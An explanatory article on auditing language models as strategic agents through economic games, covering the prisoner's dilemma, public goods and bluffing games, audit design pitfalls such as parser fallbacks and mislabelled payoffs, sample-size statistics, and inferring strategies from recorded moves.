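# Auditing language models as strategic agents through economic games

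## Language models as players in economic games

A behavioural audit is a structured test that judges a language model by its recorded choices and needs no access to its internals. Audits that borrow from economics put the model into a game, which here means any situation with fixed rules where each player's result depends on what the others do. The auditor infers from the model's moves how it tends to treat partners and rivals. These audits matter because models now act for people and firms in such situations. PYMNTS's trade-press report *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts while companies work out how much authority to give them.

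In December 2025 the AI developer Anthropic let its Claude models trade second-hand goods for 69 of its employees, in an experiment described in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed each employee about what to sell, what to buy and at what price. The agents then haggled with one another on the office messaging system, without human sign-off, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets, Anthropic gave some employees a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less, where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus acted for the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

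Those gaps measure bargaining ability, but not how the stronger model treats its counterpart. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Opus may bargain the same way with everyone while Haiku concedes sooner, Opus may press harder when a counterpart seems likely to concede, or the goods in the two groups may have differed. A firm that has to keep its suppliers for years would want to know which explanation is right, and a higher score for negotiating skill would not help it find out.

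An agent can also do its job well and still hurt its principal, the person or firm it acts for. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had a buying agent shop for headphones with a selling agent over up to four turns. Another model then read the conversation and guessed the most the buyer would pay. When the buying agent had only a description of its consumer, such as a consultant who travels a lot, the guesses rose almost one for one with the budget that the description implied. When it had a dollar budget and an instruction to keep the figure secret, the slope fell to 0.21. The agent with only a description broke no instruction, but it revealed the budget by shopping as that consumer would.

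### Ability and disposition

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across a stated range of situations. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, use the word "propensity" for what a system tends to do and "capability" for what it can do. Their list of 28 propensities includes cooperativeness (a preference for joint outcomes) and competitiveness (a preference for relative advantage). They treat these as separate scales because an agent can be high on both, as a good player in a team sport is.

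Capabilities and propensities also need different mathematical models in testing. More ability never lowers the chance of success, so the standard model of a test item has that chance rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. For propensities, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a rising S-curve by a falling one. The result is a hill-shaped curve, on which success is likely only if the propensity is neither too low nor too high. The paper gives the example of a choice between a sure $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15, but a timid chooser may take the sure $10 and a reckless one may try for the $500. Adding propensities to capabilities improved predictions of what models did, though the paper tested only four traits, including risk aversion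 but not cooperation.

The best evidence from games that models can coordinate similarly but differ in how often they cooperate comes from a comparison of 25 models over 38 games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that the models hardly differed in games that reward coordination, but their cooperation rates, the share of decisions in which a model picks the cooperative move, ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent.

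### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a buying agent and a selling agent must simultaneously decide whether to send each other an honest forecast (cooperate) or a padded one (defect). Each combination of moves gives each player a numerical payoff. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is therefore the dominant move, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. When both players reason this way, each gets 1. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A player who switched to cooperation would get 0 instead of 1.

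Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each, to mutual defection. Mutual cooperation, unlike mutual defection, is a Pareto optimum, an outcome in which no player can do better without another doing worse. The lopsided outcomes are also Pareto optimal, since any move away from them leaves the player with 5 worse off, so a Pareto optimum need not be fair. A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, although all do better if all cooperate. Any four payoffs in the same order as these create the dilemma. In repeated versions, designers usually also keep twice the cooperative payoff above the sum of the two lopsided ones, here 6 against 5, so that players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every time.

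In a repeated game, the same players meet several times and see the earlier moves. They can respond to a defection in later rounds, which can make cooperation sensible. Over ten rounds, each player scores 30 if both always cooperate and 10 if both always defect. But if both know the horizon, the number of rounds, backward induction implies that they defect in every round. Both defect in round ten because no later round can be affected. They know this in round nine, so nothing they do then can be rewarded or punished, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one.

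The argument is valid, but it relies on strong assumptions. Each player must be rational, care only about its own payoffs, and be sure that the other is the same and expects the same in return. Without that last certainty, constant defection may be a poor plan. Against tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the partner's previous move, constant defection over ten rounds earns 14, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32.

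Backward induction has no starting point when the players don't know which round is last. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability *p*, and the partner responds to one defection by defecting in every later round. Always cooperating then earns an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*), while defecting from the start earns 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more. Two audits with identical payoffs can therefore have quite different rational benchmarks because of one sentence in the instructions about how long the game lasts.

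The early working paper behind *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behavior in Large Language Models using Experimental Economics* starts from the finding that people tend to cooperate conditionally even when everyone knows the number of rounds, although backward induction predicts no cooperation. Language models vary in how closely they follow this prediction. Affonso reports that Anthropic's frontier models still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in final rounds. The newest Google models cooperated until nobody could punish them, and then always defected.

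### Four other standard games

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which three players each contribute 10 to a pool or keep it, and the program multiplies the pool and splits it equally among them. With a multiplier of 2, a player who contributes 10 gets back only 6.67 from that contribution, though it adds 20 to what the group shares. The game is meant to reveal free-riding and whether a player's contributions depend on those of others.

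In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The game shows how little a proposer thinks the responder will accept, and whether a responder will give up money to punish a low offer. The dictator game removes the right to reject, so whatever the proposer gives reflects generosity (or a wish to look generous) rather than fear of rejection. In the trust game, a sender passes on part of an endowment, the experimenter multiplies it, usually by three, and the receiver returns as much or as little as it likes. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness.

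### What sits in the player's chair

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and continues it. In a game, the prompt gives the rules and payoffs and asks a question, such as which option the model picks. A program reads the answer as a move. The model carries nothing over from one round to the next unless the program includes the earlier moves in the new prompt. People who play in a laboratory are paid for the points they earn, but a model receives no money. Its payoffs are just numbers in the prompt, so an audit also has to test whether the model acts on them as incentives.

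To produce text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the program running it chooses one. A setting called temperature controls how the program chooses. At temperature 0, it takes the most probable word, so repeated runs are nearly identical and a hundred give little more information than one. At temperature 1, it samples words in proportion to their probabilities, so the auditor needs many runs to estimate how often the model makes a given choice.

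The prompt may also contain a persona, a line describing the model's character, such as "You are selfish." Personas can change the style of play more than its substance. In Anthropic's market, one employee asked for an agent that talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and the agent did. Employees who asked for hard bargaining got no statistically significant advantage in sales or prices after Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices they had set.

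Most audits reach the model through a developer interface, which sends it little besides the auditor's prompt. A firm that buys a purchasing agent gets a model to which the vendor has added standing instructions, tools such as a supplier database or a payment system, and perhaps a memory of earlier deals. Any of these additions can change how the model plays, so the results of auditing the model alone may not hold for the whole product.

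### From stand-ins for people to subjects of study

Experimental economists built these games to study people, and over several decades they showed that people depart in regular ways from the selfish, calculating player of textbook theory. Researchers then began using language models as substitutes for the human players. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), Horton proposed treating a model as *homo silicus*, an implicit computational model of humans that an economist can give preferences and information and then observe.

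The current revision, by Horton, Filippas and Manning, demonstrates the approach with dictator games, in which a model chooses between two splits, for instance 400 for the other player and 600 for itself, or 700 and 300. Without a persona, Llama 3 70B tended to choose selfishly, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the larger total. None matched the human subjects well. With a persona such as "You only care about your own payoff", the models followed the assigned type almost perfectly. Horton and colleagues then mixed the types, roughly half selfish and half or a little less efficiency-minded, until the blend resembled the human data. This blend about halved the prediction error in a new set of two-stage games.

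Differences between models without a persona are a defect to calibrate away when the aim is to predict people, but they are the result that matters to someone about to let one of those models spend money. Horton and colleagues aim to predict people. They acknowledge in a footnote that studying the models' own behaviour is valuable, but set it aside.

*Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. The researchers had five models (GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2) play two-player, two-option games at temperature 0 for ten rounds, a number announced to the models. The neutral letters F and J stood for the options. The models played against each other, copies of themselves (self-play) and scripted opponents (programs that follow a fixed rule).

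The best-known result comes from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. One scripted opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every round after that. GPT-4 finished with 90 points and its opponent with 10. If GPT-4 had returned to cooperation after the first round, it would have scored 72 and its opponent 82.

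Akata and colleagues call this play selfish and unforgiving, but their scores support "unforgiving" better than "selfish". Against a script that always cooperated, GPT-4 earned 80 points by cooperating in all ten rounds, although any single defection would have earned 10 points instead of 8. It also earned 80 against itself, so it did not defect even in the last round, where the backward-induction case for defection is strongest. These results fit the rule "cooperate until the first defection, then stop", but GPT-4 departed from that rule when the prompt changed. When told that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. When told that players sometimes make mistakes, it went back to cooperating after a defection.

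The study also separates GPT-4's ability to predict another player's moves from its tendency to act on those predictions. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to pick the same option but each prefers a different one, and people often settle into taking turns. Against a script that alternated this way, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched only half the time. Yet when the researchers asked it to predict the script's next move, it was right from round five onward. Asking for the prediction before each move was enough to make GPT-4 alternate. When 195 people played against GPT-4, the same prompt increased successful coordination and slightly increased joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

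All of these models are long out of date, and nobody should expect a current one to play like GPT-4, but the procedure has lasted. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys a family of game benchmarks and lists Horton's work separately, under substitutes for human participants. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) turned the procedure into open-source software that runs the same game across models, languages and personas. By the end of that year, Huynh and colleagues had extended FAIRGAME and described their aim as "auditing LLMs as strategic agents". A strategic agent is a system whose best action depends on what other agents do. They define a model's "behavioural intentions" as decision rules that map past moves to the next one, and they deny that the models have genuine intentions.

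Market studies have also turned to the model's own behavior. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) examines how a buyer run by a language model behaves in an artificial market, and explicitly does not treat the buyer's responses as a measure of what households want.

### The steps of an audit

An auditor first chooses a game, because its payoffs determine which kinds of conduct the auditor can distinguish from the players' moves. The auditor then writes the prompt, deciding what to disclose about the game's length and whether to assign a persona, and picks the opponents, which can be scripts, copies of the model, other models or people. The choice of opponent limits what the auditor can learn. Akata's script defected once and then cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, so a defection by GPT-4 could either punish the script or profit from it, and the auditor couldn't infer the motive from that move alone.

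The auditor next records every move and payoff in each round, along with the exact model version and sampling settings, and infers the model's strategy from this record. The cooperation rate alone is not enough to identify a strategy, because a player that cooperates at random half the time can have the same rate as one that alternates between cooperating and defecting.

After a model plays a game, auditors check the result before anyone uses it. Akata and colleagues dropped several smaller models because these picked whichever option came first more than 95 per cent of the time, so their cooperation rates would have reflected the layout of the prompt. Once the result has been checked, a buyer, a regulator or a competition authority has to decide whether play in the game is enough to judge the agent it will actually deal with.

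## How a game audit is designed and run

The choices an auditor makes before the model's first move determine much of what the result can mean. FAIRGAME, the open-source software from Buscemi and colleagues, keeps these choices in files, which makes them easy to inspect. Later studies have reused the software and its prompts, including some of their mistakes.

### From configuration file to log

The auditor starts with a configuration file that specifies the model, the languages, the number of rounds, whether the players know that number, and the payoff table. The file also gives each player a name and, optionally, a persona. Other settings allow messages between players before each move, or end the game early when a chosen pair of moves occurs.

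The wording is in a separate file from the settings, so an auditor can change the payoffs without editing the text. This file, the prompt template, describes the game in ordinary sentences with gaps for the names and numbers. Each language has its own template. Buscemi and colleagues machine-translated theirs from English and had native speakers edit the results. The software checks that the files are consistent with each other and can then create a game for every combination of personas.

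In each round, the program fills in each player's prompt template with the payoffs, the round number and the history so far, then sends the prompt to the model. Code called a parser searches the reply for one of the allowed options and records it as the player's move. The program then looks up the payoffs for the players' moves and adds the round to the history. After the last round, it saves everything as a log.

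The players are supposed to move simultaneously, but a program usually queries one before the other. Buscemi and colleagues' pseudocode updates the history after each player's move. If implemented exactly as written, it would put the first player's move into the second player's prompt, and the game would no longer be simultaneous. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, specify that both players see only the earlier rounds and that the program scores a round once both have replied. Anyone reusing such software can read a few saved prompts to confirm that neither player sees the other's current move.

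### A public goods game with a stake of 10

The three-player public goods game that Huynh and colleagues added to FAIRGAME shows how much a cooperation rate depends on the payoffs. If *k* players contribute 10 each and the multiplier is *r*, every player receives 10*rk*/3, and contributors net 10 less than that. The study used three values of *r*.

| Multiplier | Each player, if all contribute | A lone free-rider | Each of the other two | Gain from free-riding | Group's gain from one contribution |
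|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 7.33 | −2.67 | 6.33 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 10.00 | 13.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10 |
| 2.9 | 19.00 | 19.33 | 9.33 | 0.33 | 19 |

A player gains the same amount by free-riding whatever the others do, because it always gets back *r*/3 of its own contribution. At a multiplier of 2, that gain is a third of the stake. At 2.9 there is almost no dilemma, and above 3 a selfish player would contribute.

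A 90 per cent cooperation rate at a multiplier of 2.9 is weak evidence of a cooperative disposition. Contributing costs the player only a third of a point, so a player might do it out of slight regard for the others or indifference to so small a loss. A low rate at 1.1 is weak evidence of an uncooperative disposition, since a contribution there costs the player 6.33 points and adds only 1 to the group's total. A cooperation rate means little unless the auditor also reports how much contributing cost the player and how much it added to the group's total.

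Huynh and colleagues found that cooperation generally rose with the multiplier. Free-riding is the dominant move at all three values, so players who cared only about their own payoffs and calculated correctly would never have contributed. The models were responding to something else, perhaps the group's gain or the smaller loss from contributing.

The prompt includes the sentence "Your goal is to maximize your personal payoff", so a model that keeps its 10 is following instructions. A selfish persona reinforces that instruction, and with one the three models contributed in at most about 2 per cent of decisions. A cooperative persona conflicts with it, so the cooperation rate partly measures which instruction the model follows. An auditor who wants to know how a model behaves by default should leave out both the payoff instruction and the persona, or at least run the game with and without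 them.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs that behave differently can get the same score. In the version that Buscemi and colleagues call harsh, players each receive a penalty of 8 if both defect and 5 if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the other player receives 10. Two players who take turns exploiting each other therefore average a penalty of 5 a round, the same as a pair that always cooperates, even though their cooperation rate is 50 per cent rather than 100 per cent.

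### What each design choice controls

A model that rarely cooperates in a single dilemma may be competitive, may have misread the payoffs, or may prefer whichever option comes first. A battery of games helps separate these explanations, because a model that plays coordination games well but defects in dilemmas has probably understood the rules. The main conclusion of Affonso's 38-game comparison rests on that contrast. But every game needs its own parser, scoring rule and theoretical benchmark, and any of these can be wrong.

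Labels such as "cooperate" and "betray" can push a model towards one move. FAIRGAME avoids this by calling the moves Option A and Option B. But in its prisoner's dilemma Option A is always defection, so a model that tends to pick the first option, like the small models that Akata and colleagues dropped, would seem to prefer defecting. If the auditor randomises which label stands for which move, and the order in which they appear, such a model would defect near 50 per cent of the time.

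A model's position in the game can also affect how it plays. Huynh and colleagues report that the player called Agent 1 tended to defect unconditionally, while Agent 2 played more varied and reactive strategies. They suspect that models treat the first-named player as having higher status. Swapping positions in half the games would balance out this effect.

An auditor who tells the models how many rounds a game will last can use backward induction as a benchmark, which isn't possible when the number is hidden. Stating the probability that the game continues after each round would provide another benchmark, but FAIRGAME only lets the auditor announce or hide the number of rounds, which is fixed either way. Buscemi and colleagues found that models cooperated more when they knew the number of rounds, at least where one player had a cooperative persona. Backward induction predicts the opposite,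 which is a reason to test both versions.

Han and colleagues used only self-play, which suits a market where everyone has bought the same agent. But if two copies cooperate throughout, the log contains no evidence of what either would do after a defection. Cross-play produces more varied histories, but each model's score then depends on which other models took part. A scripted opponent lets the auditor control exactly what the model responds to, although few real suppliers behave like a script.

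An audit that assigns personas to models also needs a comparison group with no persona. Buscemi and colleagues and Han and colleagues told every player that it was either cooperative or selfish, so their overall cooperation rates are averages over the two personas. Such averages can be badly misleading. In Han and colleagues' games, Qwen3 235B-A22B cooperated 43.5 per cent of the time overall, but 7.2 per cent when told it was cooperative and 79.8 per cent when told it was selfish. The prompt used neutral labels but presented the game as a criminal interrogation, and the researchers suggest that the model may have understood "cooperative" as cooperating with the interrogators.

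Model settings are also part of an audit's design. Buscemi and colleagues ran each model at its provider's default settings, with a temperature of 0.3 for Mistral Large and 1.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared how much each model's play varied between identical games, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of its temperature. Their table of models lists GPT-4, while their results discuss GPT-4o. Han and colleagues print the exact identifier of every model and note which identifiers include a date, because a provider can later assign an undated identifier to a different model.

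### Which way the payoffs run

FAIRGAME's standard prisoner's dilemma uses this table, with the row player's number first.

| | Other picks Option A | Other picks Option B |
|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Option B** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are penalties, so lower is better. Option A is defection because it gives a player the lower penalty whatever the other player does, even though both players do better if they both choose Option B than if they both choose Option A.

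In their December 2025 paper, Huynh and colleagues print the same table but call the numbers payoffs, with 10 as the temptation to defect. That would make Option B defection, but the paper also says that Option A is defection, and its results are totals of penalties. A reader who trusted the table would mistake a cooperation rate of 30 per cent for 70 per cent. In the version scaled down to a tenth, two cells are also swapped, so the printed game is no longer a dilemma, because one option is better for both players in every case. Han and colleagues, a team that includes many of the same researchers, later printed the table correctly: 0 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating alone, all to be minimised.

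They also used the logs to check that the move labels weren't reversed. If the labels are right, a player should do better when its partner cooperates. The correlation between a player's results and its partner's cooperation was 0.92, and it would have been −0.92 with the labels reversed.

The model can also misread whether higher payoffs are better or worse. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing in Vietnamese for very small stakes, tried to maximise its penalties. Han and colleagues found a worse problem in FAIRGAME's Arabic and Chinese templates, which describe the outcomes as penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward. They kept the wording to match the published protocol, and therefore treat the five languages as five different prompts. Some of the differences that Buscemi and colleagues attribute to language may come from this contradictory instruction.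 Before the game starts, an auditor can ask the model which of two outcomes is better for it, and repair or discard any prompt that produces a wrong answer.

### How one benchmark went wrong

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) give the fullest account of errors in a game audit, based on their own work. They went back to the raw replies behind 1,855 games among seven models and withdrew most of the headline results of their first release. The models had played a bluffing game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, a game of converging on the same word, and a game of giving clues and predicting the partner's confidence. A sealed-bid auction served as a control because it needed no insight into the other player. The games covered 21 pairings of different models and seven of a model with itself.

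A limit on reply length did the most damage. Each reply could use at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Several models reached the limit while reasoning and returned an empty or truncated reply. The parsers then filled in a move and recorded it as if the model had chosen it.

| Game | What the parser filled in | Worst-affected models, share of moves |
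|---|---|---|
| Bluffing | Claim 1, challenge claims of 5 or more | Kimi K2 Thinking 99.5%, GPT-5-mini 86% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Kimi K2 Thinking 78% |
| Auction | Bid half the item's value | Kimi K2 Thinking 89% |
| Same word | Stray text from the reply | Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash, over 80% each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Kimi K2's recorded cooperation fell from 77 to 5 per cent over 15 rounds because the model was failing to answer, but the first release described this as "strategic defection timing". Across all models, empty replies rose from 82 of 1,600 in the first two rounds to 239 of 1,600 in rounds nine and ten, and the moves substituted for them produced a decline in cooperation that looked like strategy. In the auction, the substitute bid was half the item's value, which is also the equilibrium bid, so a model that returned nothing looked perfectly calibrated.

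The invented moves also distorted the results of models that had answered properly. Wins against opponents that did not reply raised these models' ratings in the bluffing game by 43 to 176 points, and losses to opponents that defected automatically lowered their ratings in the prisoner's dilemma by 116 to 144 points. Recorded cooperation fell to 76 per cent in the later rounds, although it stayed between 89 and 95 per cent among real replies.

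The first release had also reported a correlation of −0.95 between skill in the clue game and skill in the bluffing game, as if empathy and cunning were opposed. A better rating method brought it to −0.81. Once the researchers removed the models with mostly invented moves, only four were left, with a correlation of −0.36 and an interval from −0.96 to 0.85. With four models, even a perfect correlation would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard in their test. The researchers now say they cannot tell from their data whether the two skills are opposed.

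A second error concerned the theoretical benchmark. In the bluffing game, each player draws a private value from 1 to 6, claims that value or a higher one, and decides how high a claim to challenge. The higher claim earns 3 points. If a player challenges a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the claim was honest, the challenger loses 2 and the honest player gains 2. Challenging a claim that is a bluff with probability *p* therefore earns 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is zero when *p* is one third. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, every challengeable claim is a bluff with exactly that probability. Players claim 5 or 6 when they draw a 1, 3 or 4 when they draw a 2, and their true value otherwise. A player then bluffs a 6 with probability 1/12 and honestly claims a 6 with probability 1/6, so one in three claims of 6 is a bluff.

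Players with values of 1 to 3 therefore bluff two thirds of the time in equilibrium. The first release gave this rate as 0.340 because the researchers had derived it from payoffs that the software never used. It then reported that the models converged to within 4 per cent of this target. The recorded rate in the last two rounds was 0.344, but it was this close to the target only because of a second, unrelated error. The parser's substitute moves were never bluffs, which pulled the average down. Among real replies, the rate was 0.515.

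The third error reversed a finding about wording. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had each played ten games of three versions of the same bluffing game: the original narrative, a formal description and bare payoffs. The first release reported that bluffing vanished in both reworded versions. But those versions had not recorded the game history in the log field that the analysis code read, so the code returned zero. The corrected figures show that Claude Haiku bluffed in 58 or 59 per cent of low-value rounds under all three wordings, while GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 8 per cent under the original and 67 and 65 per cent under the other two. Only the original used the word "bluff", and only the reworded versions displayed the legal range of claims afresh each round, so the results do not show which change mattered.

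Models still differed widely after the correction. Among those that answered, the share of low-value rounds with a bluff ranged from 11 to 73 per cent. A single fitted bluffing rate for each model predicted new games at least as well as any of the equilibrium models, which suggests that the game had measured a stable tendency more than strategic calculation. Claude Haiku bluffed more often with a 3 than with a 1, although in equilibrium a player with a 3 never bluffs. The first release also included a fitted "rationality" parameter, which measures how sharply choices follow expected payoffs. Pechon-Elkins and Chun still report it, but its formula contains the old, wrong payoffs, and they no longer interpret it as rationality. They dropped the word game from the ratings because both players always received the same score, so no model could beat another.

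Their repair counts a move as valid only if it matches what someone could recover from the raw reply. This removes the invented moves but can't restore the missing ones. A reasoning model probably runs out of space on the decisions it finds hardest, so its surviving replies may not be typical. Other models' responses to invented moves remain in the averages, since those responses were real. Running the games again with a higher limit would be better. The successor model, Kimi K2.5, returned no empty replies in 20 games of the bluffing game.

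### Safeguards

Most of these errors would have been cheap to catch. The following checks would have exposed them before anyone interpreted the results.

- Save every prompt and raw reply, and mark each move as chosen by the model or filled in by the program.
- Count empty and unreadable replies by model and by round before looking at any behaviour. Give reasoning models enough room to finish.
- Retry an unreadable reply, and know which way the final fallback pushes the result. Han and colleagues retried twice and then recorded defection, so their fallback could lower a cooperation rate but never raise it. They flagged any run in which it exceeded 2 per cent of decisions.
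- Calculate the equilibrium from the payoffs in the code that ran, and check that the prompt states the same ones.
- Put scripted players through the whole pipeline first. If a script that always cooperates doesn't come out at 100 per cent under every wording, something is wrong with the labels, the parser or the analysis.
- Make the analysis stop when data are missing. Han and colleagues' software refuses to produce a table unless every combination of model, language and payoff scale has exactly 40 games and the recorded payoffs match the intended ones.

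Even Han and colleagues could apply only part of this after the fact. They had kept a record of every attempt for one model, and none of its 40,000 decisions had needed a retry. For the others they had kept only the final moves, so the 2 per cent ceiling is all they can report.

### What 400 decisions are worth

Huynh and colleagues ran 40 games with 400 decisions in each setting of their prisoner's dilemma. Decisions within a game are not independent, because each prompt contains the earlier moves. One defection in round two can set off eight rounds of retaliation, while a friendly opening can keep both players cooperating to the end. Ten rounds of the same game therefore partly repeat the same information, and the 95 per cent margin of error for a cooperation rate of 50 per cent is wider than the 5 points or so either way that 400 independent decisions would give.

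A standard formula from survey statistics gives the information lost when decisions in the same game are correlated. If each game contributes *m* decisions and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* decisions carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With ten decisions per game and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 400 decisions are equivalent to about 73 independent ones. The margin of error grows from about 5 percentage points to 11.5, and two models would have to differ by about 16 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

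Longer games add little information. With the same correlation, 40 games can never give more information than 80 independent decisions, however many rounds they last. Counting the other player's moves also adds little, because they belong to the same 40 games. The resulting 800 decisions, 20 per game, give about as much information as 76 independent ones. Doubling the number of games doubles the information and cuts the margin of error to about 8 points.

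A correlation of 0.5 within games is realistic for some models. In Han and colleagues' data, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27.4 per cent of 4,000 decisions at the smallest payoffs, which would give a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points if the decisions were independent. The researchers instead resampled whole games with replacement 1,500 times, recalculated the rate each time, and got an interval of 23 to 32 per cent. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. The same calculation for Claude Haiku 4.5 at the standard payoffs gives about 0.2. Both figures include differences between the languages and personas that the researchers pooled, but they show why an auditor should estimate the margin from whole games rather than assume a correlation.

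An audit can record many decisions and still have too few games in each condition to measure behaviour precisely. Buscemi and colleagues collected 72,000 decisions from 3,600 games, but played only ten games for each combination of model, language, persona and payoffs. If decisions within a game have a correlation of 0.5, the cooperation rate for each combination has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculate that a pair of models must play 356 games to detect a gap of 50 rating points, at which the stronger model wins 57 per cent of the time. Their pairs played between 10 and 18 games of each type, so they make no claims about individual pairs.

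Running more games is usually affordable. Han and colleagues paid between $3.68 and $67 per model for 2,000 ten-round games, and less than $160 for the whole study, including failed runs.

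## Inferring a strategy from recorded moves

Two models can cooperate about equally often but play very differently. In Han and colleagues' games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 41.5 per cent of its decisions and Qwen3 235B-A22B in 43.5 per cent. But Qwen3 made the same move in all ten rounds in 60 per cent of its games, while Claude Haiku did so in only 9 per cent. Anyone dealing with these models would need different tactics for each, so an auditor has to identify the rule behind a model's moves as well as its cooperation rate.

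### Five rules and four possible histories

Game theorists use a few standard rules for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two of them, always cooperate and always defect, ignore the partner's moves. Tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift both open with cooperation. Tit-for-tat then copies the partner's last move, while win-stay-lose-shift repeats its own last move if that earned one of the two higher payoffs (3 or 5 in the usual table) and switches if it earned 0 or 1. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner first defects, then defects for the rest of the game.

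All of these except grim trigger are memory-one strategies, which choose each move after the first using only the previous round's moves. That round has four possible outcomes (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first). An opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome, fully describe a memory-one strategy.

| Rule | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
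|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Always defect** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat's probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, with its own move listed first, are (1, 0, 1, 0). Grim trigger has to remember the whole game, but a player that makes no mistakes can reproduce it with (1, 0, 0, 0), because every round from its first defection onward ends in DC or DD. Real players can have any probabilities between 0 and 1. An auditor estimates each one as the fraction of times the player cooperated after that outcome. A ten-round game has only nine moves that follow an earlier round, and they are divided among the four outcomes.

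If a log shows ten rounds of mutual cooperation, the model could be playing always cooperate, tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift, because all three cooperate after a round in which both players cooperated. The log rules out always defect, but even a thousand more such rounds wouldn't distinguish the other three. The difference matters because a rival could exploit an unconditional cooperator in every round, but tit-for-tat only once before it retaliates.

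To separate the rules, the game has to reach an outcome after which they prescribe different moves.

| | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay-lose-shift | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | CD, DD | CD, DC | CD, DC, DD |
| **Tit-for-tat** | | DC, DD | DC |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | | | DD |

A scripted opponent that cooperates once, defects twice and then cooperates again separates all five rules within five rounds.

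| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Script** | C | D | D | C | C |
| **Always cooperate** | C | C | C | C | C |
| **Always defect** | D | D | D | D | D |
| **Tit-for-tat** | C | C | D | D | C |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | C | C | D | C | C |
| **Grim trigger** | C | C | D | D | D |

A single defection by the opponent would not distinguish win-stay-lose-shift from grim trigger. After punishing it, a win-stay-lose-shift player earns a high payoff by defecting against a cooperator, so it keeps defecting, as grim trigger does. Akata and colleagues' best-known result, in which GPT-4 met a single defection and never cooperated again, has this ambiguity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-4 on this evidence as "a particularly unforgiving player", which fits grim trigger. But a win-stay-lose-shift player would make the same ten moves because of the payoff,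 not because it was unforgiving.

Even a good script can't produce every outcome. A model that never defects never reaches DC or DD, so an auditor would have to override one of its moves to see how it plays after them. Auditors can also vary the history by using random opponents. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) used opponents that cooperated with a set probability and found that three older models rarely defected first. However, a random opponent doesn't respond to the model's moves, so reciprocating has no benefit and the best reply is always to defect.

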